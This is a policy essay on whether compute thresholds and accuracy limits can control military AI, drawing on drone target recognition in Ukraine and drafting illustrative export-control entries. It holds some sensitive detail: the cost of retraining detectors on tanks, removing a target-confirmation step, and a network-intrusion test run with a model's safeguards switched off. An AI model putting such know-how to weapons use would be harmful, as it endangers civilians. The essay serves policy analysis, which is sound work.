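Armies use AI largely to find things, such as a vehicle in hours of video or a fuel tank in front of a drone's camera. Military staffs call this work ISTAR (intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance). *Mind the Gap* (2024) argued that rules based on training compute miss nearly all of the AI used for this work. Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West wrote the paper at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large AI companies, with Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal.

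### The argument of "Mind the Gap"

Policy makers debating the 2023 US order and its threshold of 10²⁶ operations concentrated on the risk that a very capable model might help somebody build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Khlaaf and colleagues think this was the wrong risk to focus on. They call it hypothetical and point out that armies were already using AI to select targets. Their main examples are Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, three systems that the Israeli army used in Gaza. All three relied on personal data, and the paper links their error-prone predictions to a high civilian death toll. None of them is a foundation model, so a rule about foundation models would not have covered them at any threshold.

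The paper also warned that commercial general-purpose models would be used for the same work. In 2024 the evidence for this was mostly sales pitches. Microsoft suggested that images from OpenAI's DALL-E could help Pentagon computers "see" a battlefield, Primer Technologies advertised a platform that wrote targeting reports from public sources, and Scale AI offered US special forces an "AI ammo-factory". The evidence is better now. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Insider's *General AI* (2026) describes the role played in Ukraine's war effort by Palantir, a data-analysis company, and by a military start-up founded by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google.

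Khlaaf and colleagues object to compute thresholds partly because almost no model had reached 10²⁶ operations when they wrote. That objection is no longer strong, since at least two models had done so by mid-2025 and forecasters expected many more. They also argue that developers can match a large model's abilities with much less compute, and Kimi K3 is evidence for this. Their most important objection for export control is that a compute threshold doesn't cover small models built for one military task, even though such a model may do that task better than a general one.

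They are less convincing when they argue that keeping model weights private is futile because outsiders can extract a model's contents through its public interface. One paper they cite, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, describes an attack that recovered only the final layer. An outsider can also distil the model, but the resulting imitation may lack some of the original's abilities.

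The paper's broadest claim is that AI systems have no unique hardware or software that a government could restrict without also restricting ordinary computing. Researchers developed the basic design of neural networks between the 1960s and the 1980s, and today's networks run on graphics chips. According to Khlaaf and colleagues, an AI system is unique only in what it learns from its data.

This is largely right about programs and chips. The code that runs a detector for tanks can also run a detector for ripe tomatoes, and the US limit on AI chips covered a gaming card. But what a system has learned is stored in its weights, and a weights file is a distinct component that a government can put on a list, as the United States briefly did. The file is hard to describe, because a tank detector and a tomato detector can have the same number of weights, the same structure and the same training compute.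 The claim therefore holds in a narrower form, which is that the usual measurements of this component don't show what it is for.

Defenders of compute thresholds can reply that nobody meant them to cover narrow systems, so the 10²⁶ threshold is not flawed for missing a drone's software. Heim and Koessler proposed using compute to select general-purpose models for closer inspection. The 2023 order applied its main threshold to models with broad uses, and the EU's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes.

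The reply works for safety laws such as California's, which address accidents and misuse involving the most capable models, but not for export controls meant to limit military capabilities. The missile regime can leave out rifles because the Wassenaar munitions list covers them. A government that adopted a compute threshold as its only control on AI models would have no other list to cover a drone's software.

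### How much compute a drone's detector needs

An object detector is a neural network that draws boxes around the things it recognises in a picture and labels each one. YOLOv8, from Ultralytics, is a popular family of detectors that anyone can download. Ultralytics' *YOLOv8 vs YOLOX* lists the largest version at 68.2 million parameters and 257.8 billion operations per picture, and the smallest at 3.2 million parameters and 8.7 billion operations.

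As with language models, training takes roughly three times as many operations as running the finished network. Suppose the developer uses the 118,000 training pictures in COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs, and goes through them 500 times:

(2.578 × 10¹¹) × 3 × 118,000 × 500 ≈ 4.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

This is about two million times below the 10²⁶ threshold. The factor of three and the number of passes are assumptions, but even a total ten times higher would be 200,000 times below it. A single A100 chip working at 40 per cent of its rated speed would finish in about four days, as would a good gaming card. The weights would take up about 136 megabytes.

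Lowering the threshold doesn't solve the problem. A gaming card running for 24 hours at 40 per cent of its peak speed performs about 1.1 × 10¹⁹ operations. A threshold of 10¹⁹ operations would cover almost any model that a student trained on such a card for a full day, but would still miss the smallest YOLOv8, which takes about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ operations to train on the same assumptions.

Most developers would start from a model that has already been trained. Ultralytics supplies detectors trained to recognise COCO's 80 classes of object, and a user can continue the training with other pictures. An army that trained the largest version on 5,000 labelled pictures of tanks, going through them 100 times, would need about 3.9 × 10¹⁷ operations, or less than an hour on one A100.

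### Target recognition in the war in Ukraine

On 6 July 2026 a Molniya, a small winged Russian drone, killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Ukrainian investigators believe that it chose its final target without human involvement. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* that experts consider these the first people Russia has killed this way.

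Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of an investigation by *The New York Times*, describes a drone that had a camera but no antenna for contact with an operator. It flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. It carried a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer that costs a few hundred dollars. The computer was not encrypted, and on it the investigators found pictures of the terrain, which the drone could use to stay on course, and code that they said showed which kinds of target it had learned to recognise. An operator apparently programs such a drone to fly to a place such as a petrol station, where the software looks for a particular object, such as a propane tank.

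The account comes from one side in a war. The reporters photographed Nvidia modules in the wreckage of two other drones, but the wreckage of the one that killed the three people does not appear in the article. A drone without an antenna might also be flying to fixed coordinates without recognition software. The strongest evidence is therefore the code, and the public description of it comes from Ukrainian officials and experts.

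Less complete forms of target recognition are already common. According to Meduza, armies have so far used machine vision on a large scale only in the last stage of an attack, to lock on to a target that an operator has already picked. This is valuable because jamming often cuts the operator's link as the drone gets close. After its raid on Russian bomber bases in June 2025, Ukraine's security service said that some of its drones had lost their signal and used AI to continue along a planned route. Ukraine is also testing systems that select their own targets in Russian-annexed Crimea. *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку*, a September 2026 report by the Ukrainian news agency УНН, concludes that AI helps drones and missiles navigate and recognise targets under jamming but cannot yet fully replace the operator.

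None of the usual numbers would have singled out the Zaporizhzhia drone. A detector that runs on a Jetson Orin is far too small to approach 10²⁶ operations. The computer is also well below the US limit for AI chips. Nvidia advertises its fastest Orin module at 275 trillion 8-bit operations a second, a figure that includes calculations the chip can skip. Without those, its TPP is about:

137.5 × 8 = 1,100

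The main limit is 4,800, and the modules that cost a few hundred dollars are slower still. Yet running the largest YOLOv8 on 30 pictures a second takes only 7.7 trillion operations a second, about 6 per cent of the fastest module's rated speed. Dubow (2026) stresses in *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone* that Russia built this weapon while struggling in the wider AI race. A threshold that identifies the leaders of that race would have pointed officials to other countries.

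Cheap software can also weaken the older limits on physical parts. In October 2026, a Ukrainian defence adviser warned that Russia was equipping its Geran attack drones to navigate by Google map imagery (Murdoch, 2026, *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery*). A poor accelerometer's errors accumulate during a flight, but a drone can correct its position every few minutes by comparing the ground below with stored images, the same ones civilians use. It may therefore reach its target with sensors too inaccurate to be on any control list.

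### What an accuracy score leaves out

A drafter might try to define military detectors by how well they work, as the lists do for navigation systems. Two figures describe a detector's errors. Sensitivity is the share of real targets that it flags, and specificity is the share of other objects that it correctly ignores. Suppose both are 95 per cent. The share of alerts that are correct then depends on p, the proportion of objects in view that are really targets:

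share correct = 0.95p ÷ (0.95p + 0.05(1 − p))

If one object in ten is a target, 1,000 objects include 100 targets. The detector flags 95 of them and wrongly flags 45 of the other 900 objects, so 95 of its 140 alerts are correct, or 68 per cent. If only one object in a thousand is a target, 100,000 objects include 100 targets. The detector again flags 95 of them, but it also wrongly flags 4,995 other objects, so fewer than 2 per cent of its alerts are correct.

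The same detector could therefore be fairly reliable against an armoured column on an empty road and nearly useless over a city, where it would scan thousands of cars, vans and rooftop water tanks for every target. For 68 per cent of its alerts over the city to be correct, its developers would have to cut false alarms from one in 20 harmless objects to about one in 2,200.

Overall accuracy, the share of all objects that the detector classifies correctly, is an even worse basis for a rule. If one object in a thousand is a target, a program that never flags anything is 99.9 per cent accurate, so a threshold of 95 per cent would put it on the control list.

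Published scores depend just as heavily on the test pictures. Ultralytics reports scores on COCO of 53.9 out of 100 for the largest YOLOv8 and 37.3 for the smallest. The measure, mean average precision, counts a box as correct only if it has the right label and overlaps enough with the box a person drew. It is averaged over all 80 classes and ten standards of overlap, from loose to very strict. The classes include people, lorries, boats and aeroplanes, but not tanks.

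A limit of 50 on the COCO test would cover the three largest versions of YOLOv8, none of which has a label for tanks. If an army retrained the largest version to recognise only tanks, it would no longer detect the objects COCO tests for, and its score would fall far below 50. The limit would then no longer cover the detector, although it had become a military product.

Officials could write a test with military vehicles instead, but they would have to choose the camera height, the weather, the season, and how well the vehicles were hidden. A detector that does well on last summer's pictures may do badly in snow or against inflatable decoys. Developers therefore highly value recordings from real fighting. *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* (Hale, 2026) reports that the company Enabled Intelligence plans to train targeting models on 500,000 hours of video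 from the war. A model's size and its score on a public test would not show whether its developer had access to such material.

An accuracy threshold also can't separate military detectors from civilian ones, because civilian users often need more accuracy than an army does. A mountain rescue team needs to find a person on a hillside, and a gas company may want a drone that can recognise and inspect propane tanks. A carmaker couldn't sell a car that missed one pedestrian in twenty, but an army that launches cheap drones in waves can tolerate far more misses than that.

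#### Why the less accurate weapon may be worse

The Zaporizhzhia drone seems to have missed its target. According to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), it was trying to reach a petrol station when it crashed into a wall, and its debris killed three people. A rule that controlled detectors above a given accuracy might have exempted this drone's detector because it was not accurate enough.

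Compute and accuracy thresholds are based on the assumption that better performance means more danger. A more accurate accelerometer is more dangerous, at least to an army it might be used to attack. But a drone that can't tell a water tank from a fuel tank may be more dangerous to people living near the target than one that can, and if it has no radio link, nobody can call it off.

Numbers can also compensate for poor accuracy. If each drone has a 30 per cent chance of hitting its target and the chances are independent, the chance that at least one of six succeeds is:

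1 − 0.7⁶ ≈ 0.88

The attacker may be satisfied with that, but on average about four of the six drones come down elsewhere, and some of them explode there.

Reversing the rule to cover detectors below a given accuracy would make no sense, because it would apply to every beginner's project. Accuracy belongs in the tests an army runs before using a weapon, and perhaps in the conditions of an export licence, but it does not work as a boundary between military and civilian software.

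### Entries that follow military function

Governments already have lists that define weapons without reference to accuracy or compute. The UK's Military List covers equipment specially designed for military use that acquires, recognises or tracks targets, or that combines data from several sensors. It also covers unmanned aircraft of any range or payload, including "autonomous programmable vehicles", if they are specially designed or modified for military use.

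The software entries are the most relevant to AI. One covers software specially designed or modified to let unlisted equipment perform the military functions of listed equipment. A detector that turns a camera drone into a guided weapon fits this description well. Another covers any other software specially designed or modified for military use. Because it includes modified software, this entry applies to a civilian detector that somebody has retrained on tanks. A note also refers exporters of general-purpose computers with the first kind of software installed to the entries for military equipment, so loading a targeting program onto a Jetson Orin may change the computer's legal status.

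It is less clear whether these entries cover a model's weights on their own. The UK government defines software as programs, and a program as a sequence of instructions, whereas weights are numbers that a program reads. Weights may instead count as "technology", since the list's examples of technology include models and tables. Only information "peculiarly responsible" for the controlled function qualifies. Weights that make a detector recognise tanks probably qualify, but the list was written before this question arose, and a court could disagree.

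Khlaaf and colleagues consider data the key to any effective control on AI, and they note that munitions lists may already cover some military data. One British entry covers "libraries" (collections of technical information that can improve a system's performance) that are specially designed or modified for military use with listed equipment. A set of labelled infrared pictures of enemy vehicles might qualify, but Google's map images would not, because Google made them for general use.

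#### Swarming and autonomous flight

The US Munitions List, as published in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, has more specific entries that define systems by what they do. The entry on swarming covers flight control and vehicle management systems for unmanned aircraft that operate without human input, avoid collisions with one another, fly in formation, and adapt in real time to changes in the "operational/threat environment" or, if they carry weapons, coordinate their targeting. Another entry covers flight control systems that change an aircraft's path without pilot or operator input to reduce the risk from hostile threats. A third covers accessories specially designed to give a firearm automatic targeting.

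None of these entries uses the term "artificial intelligence" or sets a limit on compute. An engineer could test the swarming entry by flying several drones together, changing their surroundings and watching how they respond. Drones in a light show also fly in formation, but they usually follow fixed paths, so they would not meet the adaptation condition. The slash in "operational/threat" is harder to interpret. If a change in the operational environment alone is enough, crop-spraying drones that rearrange themselves when the wind changes might be on the munitions list.

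As far as the evidence shows, the Zaporizhzhia drone would have met neither the swarming entry nor the one on hostile threats. It flew in a group, but the drones were not exchanging radio signals, and nobody has reported that they coordinated or dodged anything. It would still be on the American list, because the eCFR also lists any aircraft that is armed or specially designed to deliver munitions or destroy targets. The drone's most novel feature makes no difference to this. Similarly, a note on ground vehicles applies whether the vehicle is controlled manually, remotely or autonomously.

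A connection to a weapon seems to be the best single sign of military function. The American list has entries for fire control computers, bomb racks, and the electronics that link an aircraft's computer to its weapons. An inspector can trace the wiring, and a supplier can't remove the link without removing the product's military value. But the link is usually the last part added, and on a small drone it can be very simple. Many ordinary camera drones can carry a small release mechanism, which hobbyists use to drop fishing bait and soldiers use to drop grenades.

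### Models that change after export

All these tests apply to a product at export, but an AI model can gain its military function later. The table shows the test results for a large YOLOv8 detector, as a foreign customer might download it, and for the drone of July 2026.

| Test | General detector | Finished drone | What a buyer can do after export |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute above 10²⁶ | Not covered | Not covered | Retrain the model with very little compute |
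| COCO score above 50 | Covered | Probably not covered | Retrain the model, which lowers the score |
| Designed or modified for military use | Not covered | Covered | Modify the model abroad |
| Swarming, or flight that adapts to threats | Not covered | Apparently not covered | Add the software later |
| Armed, or designed to carry weapons | Not covered | Covered | Attach the weapon near the front |
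| End-use control | Covered only if a supplier knows of the military use | Covered if a supplier knows of the military use | Buy through a reseller |

The design-purpose test classifies the drone correctly but gives the exporting country little control over the detector, which is a civilian product with a civilian history when it crosses the border. The modification that would put it on the Military List takes less than an hour and happens in another country, possibly on the orders of that country's government.

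American rules reach somewhat further. The Munitions List covers "defense services" as well as goods, so an American engineer who helps a foreign army retrain a detector for a listed drone may need a licence even if no controlled file crosses a border. Khlaaf and colleagues also note that US export rules can apply to a foreign product if at least 25 per cent of it is controlled American content. For most destinations, a published detector and an unlisted computer would add little or nothing to that share. Neither rule stops a foreign army whose own engineers can retrain the detector.

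End-use controls, which are catch-all rules based on the customer's purpose, are the obvious way to deal with later changes, but they work only if someone knows that purpose. Resale makes it easy to lose track of. Nvidia does not sell its Jetson Orin computer in Russia, but buyers can get it there through resale markets, as Ruberry reports. The original seller and the next one may both have had honest customers and not known where the computer would end up. A better technical definition of the computer would not have helped, because the United States and its allies have restricted most exports of electronics to Russia since 2022, whatever their performance.

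Anyone can download a detector from a public website without giving a name, so there is no customer to question, and the exemption for published software already excludes the detector from the list. End-use controls are more promising for goods and services supplied under contract. A company that sells 500,000 hours of combat video, or that trains a model for a client, knows who the client is and will almost certainly learn what the client wants. A company that runs a model on its own computers can also watch for military use, but it may not be able to tell whether a customer who asks about vehicles in aerial photographs is planning an attack or studying traffic.

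General language models raise a harder problem, because an army may not need to modify them. An intelligence officer can paste intercepted messages into an ordinary commercial model and ask which senders seem to be commanders. The model is not specially designed for military use and nobody has connected it to a weapon, yet the army may add a person to a target list because of its answer. Of the tests in the table, only an end-use control could apply, and only if the supplier noticed the military use.

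Khlaaf and colleagues propose two remedies for this. One is to keep personal data out of commercial models' training data, so that the models contain less information about people an army might want to find. That could protect someone whose details are on the public internet, but in the example the officer supplies the messages, so the model doesn't need to have seen them in training. It would also have made no difference to a drone that looks for propane tanks.

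Their other proposal is to separate military AI from commercial models. They recommend it mainly for security, because nobody can fully trace the data and labour behind a commercial model, and an enemy might have tampered with either. Separation would also make export control easier. A model built only for an army would be specially designed for military use, so the existing munitions lists could cover it without a threshold. However, the Pentagon's contracts with the four AI companies suggest that armies and civilians will use much the same models.

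## What would entries that never say "AI" catch and miss?

The munitions entries on swarming and armed aircraft describe dangerous systems without the term "AI", but they mostly apply to finished equipment. Drafters could try the same method on software and model weights. The three entries below are illustrations, which no government has proposed:

- Parameter entry: numerical parameters that a program has set by fitting them to data, if the fitting took 10²⁶ or more arithmetic operations, including any later fitting of the same parameters.
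- Targeting entry: software specially designed or modified to detect objects in data from a sensor, classify them and select which of them a weapon will engage, without a human decision on the individual object.
- Intrusion entry: software that takes full control of the reference network in at least three of ten attempts, each lasting no more than 24 hours, without human input after the start.

A technical note would define the "reference network" as a simulated company network, like the one the British and American institutes used to test Kimi K3. Testers would switch off the supplier's safeguards and give a language model the software it needs to run commands.

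### Eight cases

In *How VADER is your AI?*, Bezerra, Brownlee and colleagues (2024) recommend testing a legal definition of AI on a set of examples before adopting it. Their examples include AI techniques, other kinds of computing, and work from fields such as statistics and engineering. They scored proposals from the United States, Britain, the EU and Brazil, and none passed. The EU's draft, for instance, covered all of mathematical optimisation, much of which has nothing to do with AI.

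An entry that never says "AI" should be judged by whether it covers the systems that led officials to make the rule and leaves out the rest. This follows Schuett's advice to start from the risk. Bezerra and colleagues had a different standard, which was that a definition should cover all AI and nothing else.

The table applies the entries to eight systems. Suppose the frontier language model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train and takes over the reference network six times in ten, about as often as the best models in the July tests. A different company trained the distilled model, the ten-billion-weight model described earlier, on a trillion tokens of the frontier model's answers, using 6 × 10²² operations. The warehouse system and the drone's guidance module both use a detector the size of the largest YOLOv8, which took about 5 × 10¹⁹ operations to train.

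The weather model is Google DeepMind's GraphCast, which learned from decades of past weather in about four weeks on 32 chips. Even at the chips' full rated speed, that comes to:

32 × (2.75 × 10¹⁴ per second) × (2.4 × 10⁶ seconds) ≈ 2.1 × 10²² operations

The chess engine is DeepMind's AlphaZero. It learned by playing against itself for about nine hours on 5,000 chips, which could have performed at most 1.5 × 10²² operations in that time. The hiring tool scores applications on twenty factors, such as years of experience, and learned from 50,000 past applications how much weight to give each factor. Training it with 100 passes through those applications takes about 6 × 10⁸ operations, which a phone can do in under a second.

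| Case | Parameter entry | Targeting entry | Intrusion entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier language model | Covered | Disputed: can choose targets, but nobody designed it to | Covered |
| Distilled model | Disputed: depends on whether the original model's training counts | Disputed, for the same reason | Disputed: depends on the test result |
| Weather model | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
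| Chess engine | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Shop's recommender | Disputed: depends on how updates count | Not covered | Not covered |
| Warehouse vision system | Not covered | Disputed: depends on the meaning of "weapon" | Not covered |
| Drone guidance module | Not covered | Covered if it picks its own target | Not covered |
| Hiring tool | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

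### What counts towards 10²⁶ operations?

The parameter entry is less precise than its single number suggests, because the number depends on what the exporter counts. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, lists several open questions. Training runs often fail and restart from a saved copy, and it is unclear whether work done twice should count twice. It is also unclear whether to count compute spent generating artificial training data, such as AlphaZero's practice games. If a model keeps learning while customers use it, some of the compute for running it might count as training.

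The shop's recommender raises this last question. Suppose a very large online shop updates its recommender around the clock with 8,000 H200 chips, working at 40 per cent of their rated speed. In a year they perform:

8,000 × (3.96 × 10¹⁴ per second) × (3.15 × 10⁷ seconds) ≈ 10²⁶ operations

The draft counts the operations used to update the same parameters later, so the recommender would be on the list after a year, even though each daily update is small and the system still only predicts what people will buy. Without that clause, a developer could stay below the limit by splitting one long training run into several short ones. A drafter could exempt recommenders by purpose, as the American rule on remote access does, or stop counting operations after a fixed period, but the second option would let developers avoid the limit by spreading training over a longer time.

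The entry would miss the distilled model, whose own training took less than a thousandth of the threshold. Counting the computation used to generate its training text adds little. If the frontier model uses 100 billion parameters for each token, generating a trillion tokens of answers takes about 2 × 10²³ operations. The total reaches 10²⁶ only if the exporter includes the frontier model's original training, which another company carried out.

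A drafter could add "or parameters fitted mainly to the output of such parameters". This would cover the distilled model, but also an e-mail sorter trained on a frontier model's answers. An exporter who bought a training set might not know which model had generated it. Ball and Ramakrishnan also ask whether a new model should count if a covered model designed it. They think such questions can be answered, but a rule has to settle them clearly, and jurisdictions may settle them differently.

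*Beyond Training* (2026) cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on four ways besides distillation to stay under the limit: fine-tuning a smaller trained model, reusing parts of existing models, enlarging a trained model, and using unusually large amounts of compute when running the model. The draft's clause on later fitting covers some fine-tuning, but only if the exporter knows how much compute the original developer used. None of the compute thresholds that *Beyond Training* compares imposes duties based on the compute used to run a model. Adams and colleagues point out that California's law may not account for several small models that work together.

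These omissions become more serious if the danger lies in reaching a fixed level of ability. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) gives as examples reliably reproducing a software vulnerability and guiding a novice through part of the work on a biological weapon. Ability beyond that level may add little to the harm, so it matters less that small developers remain behind the leaders. They may eventually reach the dangerous level on a modest budget, with models that the parameter entry would not cover.

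The entry also covers too much. It has no limiting term such as "general-purpose", so a video generator or a much larger successor to GraphCast would need a licence once its training passed 10²⁶ operations. Of the eight cases, only the shop's recommender shows this, because the other specialised systems took far less compute to train. Kumar and Manning expect the number of models above the threshold to rise by a larger amount each year, and some of those models will probably be harmless.

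An exporter can apply the parameter entry using only its own training records, at least for a model it built from scratch. Officials have less information, because existing thresholds rely on figures developers report themselves and, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes, there is no independent technical means of checking them. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that it is still unclear how to count operations for various types of system. Even *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) calls the thresholds "simple and clean, albeit imprecise", and recommends them for choosing which models to examine. The parameter entry would be adequate for that purpose, but as the sole test for an export licence it would miss the distilled model and most military software.

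### When does software choose a target?

The targeting entry covers the drone's guidance module at any size, which no compute threshold could do. The entry applies because no human decided which individual object the drone would hit, even if the operator told it to look for propane tanks near a petrol station.

If the operator picks a particular vehicle on a screen and the drone just keeps following it after losing its radio link, the module isn't covered. This follows the common legal and moral distinction between a weapon that finds its own target and one that a person has aimed. But both kinds of module need to recognise an object from changing angles, and a programmer might turn the uncovered kind into the covered kind by removing the step in which the operator confirms the target. A supplier could therefore sell a module with a confirmation button and leave the customer to disable the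 button. Adding "or able to do so after a change of settings" to the entry would close the simplest version of this loophole.

The entry has to mention a weapon, or it could cover the warehouse system, which detects parcels with a camera, classifies them by size and selects one for a robot arm to pick up. If the entry required only that the software select objects "for engagement", a lawyer could argue that the arm engages the parcel. Adding "weapon" excludes the warehouse system but leaves some other cases unclear. Some farm robots detect weeds, distinguish them from crops and kill them with a laser, and an exporter would want a note on whether that laser is a weapon.

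The frontier model is harder to classify. With a little extra software, a model that accepts pictures can probably pick out military vehicles in an aerial photograph and rank them for attack. If the entry covered software "capable of" choosing targets, it would cover every such model, including those used to identify garden plants. The draft instead covers software "specially designed or modified" for that purpose, so a general model stays off the list until someone adapts it. The adaptation may happen abroad, as with the civilian detectors described earlier.

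The entry also covers weapons that hardly anyone would call AI. Since 1980 American warships have carried Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that in its automatic mode detects incoming missiles, identifies which are threats and fires at them. Its software meets the definition, and rightly so, because the reason for the rule applies equally to old and new methods of choosing a target. Munitions lists cover naval guns anyway.

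The entry's worst omission is software that chooses people from records, such as Lavender, the Israeli system described earlier, which worked from personal data. Extending the entry from sensors to "any data" would include Lavender, but the words "without a human decision" could still exclude a system whose suggestions an officer approves with a click. Changing them to "without meaningful human review" would cover more of these cases, but that phrase is as vague as "significant human oversight" in the US defence act.

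An inspector could test part of the definition by playing recorded video to the software and checking whether it picks out a target by itself. This test would not show whether the output steers a weapon or a camera, so the inspector would also need to examine the wiring or the design records.

### A hacking test as a legal boundary

The intrusion entry is the most like a rocket's range, because it measures what the finished product can do. If the distilled model takes over the network three times in ten, it is on the list, however little compute its developer used.

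Ten attempts give only a rough measurement, however. If a program's true success rate is one in ten and its attempts are independent, its chance of at least three successes is:

1 − (0.9¹⁰ + 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹ + 45 × 0.1² × 0.9⁸) ≈ 0.07

About 7% of such programs would be listed by luck. A program with a true rate of 60% would fail the test only about 1% of the time, but one with a true rate of exactly 30% would fail nearly 40% of the time. More attempts would reduce these errors.

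The US government has already adopted a test-based boundary of this kind, though it applies only to "AI models". An order President Trump signed in June 2026 calls for a classified process to assess models' "advanced cyber capabilities" (Federal Register, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency determines which models count as "covered frontier models". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gives 1 August as the deadline for defining the term. The think tank IAPS pointed out that the order did not specify which factors would decide coverage or how much the public would learn about them.

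The White House completed its voluntary framework for testing AI models in August but didn't release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished in mid-October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed which models the framework covered among the things outsiders didn't know.

Officials have a good reason to keep the test secret, since a developer who knew it could train a model to fail. But an exporter can't check a product against a secret test. As a compromise, officials could publish the type of network, the number of attempts and the pass mark, and keep the particular flaws secret. Developers could then build a similar network and estimate the result fairly well in advance.

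Ball and Ramakrishnan also object that rules based on dangerous abilities give developers a reason not to look for them, since finding one would bring a model under regulation. They add that such abilities are hardest to assess during training, when some of the danger may already exist. This timing problem matters less for export licences, because a product is finished before anyone exports it. Developers would still have a reason not to look, unless officials ran the tests themselves or required exporters to run them.

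The entry is deliberately narrow and doesn't cover biological weapons or fraud. It does cover some software that isn't AI, such as a conventional worm that spreads through the reference network by itself. China's draft ban on malicious code is limited to "AI-driven" technology for generating and mutating it. According to Xinhuanet, the ministry fears such technology could be used to attack critical infrastructure or get around national defences. Virus writers were already using programs to mutate malicious code in the early 1990s, long before modern AI. The "AI-driven" label would exclude such programs for a reason unrelated to the stated risk.

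### Is "learned parameters" just another name for AI?

The intrusion and targeting entries would apply to software written by hand, but the parameter entry would not. "Parameters that a program has set by fitting them to data" is close to a definition of machine learning, which accounts for nearly everything people now call AI. A critic could fairly say that the drafter has replaced the label with a description of the same technology.

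The description also leaves some cases unclear. A straight line fitted to house prices has two parameters that a program set from data. Programmers of traditional chess engines choose many of the rules by hand but let a program adjust the values of the pieces. Weather forecasters who use conventional physics begin by adjusting millions of numbers for temperature, wind and pressure to match recent observations, which is also a kind of fitting.

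With a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, exporters rarely have to decide whether a computation counts as learning. Fitting a line to house prices takes a few thousand operations, and an hour of fitting on a weather computer that performs 10¹⁸ operations a second takes 3.6 × 10²¹, so both are far below the threshold. The Wassenaar entry for "neural network integrated circuits" has no such threshold, so disputes about the term can affect ordinary products.

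The return of the label therefore does little harm to legal certainty, but it ties the entry to one method of building software. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that progress may come to depend more on methods that need less compute, including ones that combine neural networks with explicit rules. A simpler way around the entry is to have a frontier model write an ordinary program that breaks into networks, since that program has no learned parameters. The parameter entry would cover the model but not the program, whereas the intrusion entry could cover both.

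A term can be measurable and still draw an irrelevant distinction. For example, "fitted to data" would cover GraphCast but not a physics simulation that makes the same forecast, though export officials have no reason to treat the two differently.

### The hiring tool

None of the entries covers the hiring tool, even though it could do serious harm by unfairly rejecting thousands of people. Changing the numbers would not help, because a threshold low enough to include 6 × 10⁸ operations would include almost every program ever trained on data.

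That harm can itself be measured. Under guidelines that US agencies adopted in 1978, officials compared the share of applicants selected from each group. They generally treated a rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of an adverse effect. Suppose the tool passes 50 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women who apply to one company:

30 ÷ 50 = 0.6

This is well below 0.8. At another company the same tool passes 50 per cent of men and 45 per cent of women, a ratio of 0.9. The ratios might differ because the tool gives marks for unbroken employment, and many women who applied to the first company had taken career breaks. The software is identical at both companies, so no property of the file could distinguish the two cases, because the ratio depends on the applicants as well as the tool.

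The harm also depends on what the employer does with the score. A company might use it to reject people without reading their applications, or to suggest training courses to existing staff. A control list works for missiles because long range makes them dangerous in enough hands to justify requiring a licence, but it doesn't work for harms that exist only in certain workplaces, courts or hospitals.

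If the tool is a frontier language model instructed to rank applicants, the parameter entry covers it, but because of its training compute, and an export licence would not help a rejected applicant.

### Lists of uses

An alternative to technical parameters is to list uses. Annex III of the EU's AI Act names eight areas in which an AI system may count as high-risk, including education, policing, border control and employment. The employment item covers systems intended for placing targeted job advertisements, filtering applications or evaluating candidates. It applies to both a scoring formula of twenty numbers and a language model, as long as each counts as an AI system.

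Regulators could drop that condition. A rule on "software that ranks or rejects job applicants" would cover the hiring tool whatever its method. It would also cover a spreadsheet that adds up marks for qualifications. Including the spreadsheet is defensible, because it can treat applicants as unfairly as a neural network can.

But lists of uses have their own vague terms. HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators seriously considered until March 2025, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for any AI system that made decisions with a "material impact" on people's access to jobs, banking, housing or similar services, or on the terms they got. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a company might have had to assess its use of social media just because it advertised a job there, since the platform's algorithm decides who sees the ad. The same might have applied to a manager who asked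 a language model to help write the job description.

This example is somewhat stretched, but not absurd, since Annex III explicitly mentions targeted job advertisements. The AI Act deals with minor uses by exempting some systems that perform only a narrow or preparatory task, provided they don't profile people. These exemptions serve much the same purpose as the notes in a control-list entry, though their wording is less exact.

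In the closing chapter of Adams and colleagues, Garcia suggests going further and regulating the harm itself. Discrimination and unsafe products are older than AI, and a law against them need not identify any software. He warns that laws built around a technology can favour whatever design legislators knew. For example, early American telecommunications law was written for telephone circuits, and lawyers had trouble fitting data networks into it. A general law against discrimination would cover the hiring tool at both companies, but only its use at the first would violate the law. But a rejected applicant may never learn that a program made the decision, so a separate duty to disclose or test such programs may still be useful.

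Neither approach can replace a control list at the border. A language model has many uses, and the exporter doesn't know which one the buyer intends. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that some risks arise during training, before anyone uses the model, and that users can seldom detect these risks.

### Rules for companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating the large companies that develop frontier models. Their sample text covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on "covered artificial intelligence research and development" in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The duties would apply to the company's activities as a whole, including protecting its secret methods and vetting staff, which rules about models tend to miss.

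They compare regulating companies with American financial regulation, where many duties depend on the type and size of the institution because its products change quickly and a failure in one part can spread to others. Drug regulators instead approve individual products, which change much less once they are on sale. A rule about companies also means regulators don't have to decide when a modified model counts as a new one. A company could report at regular intervals on any major new abilities it had found in its systems.

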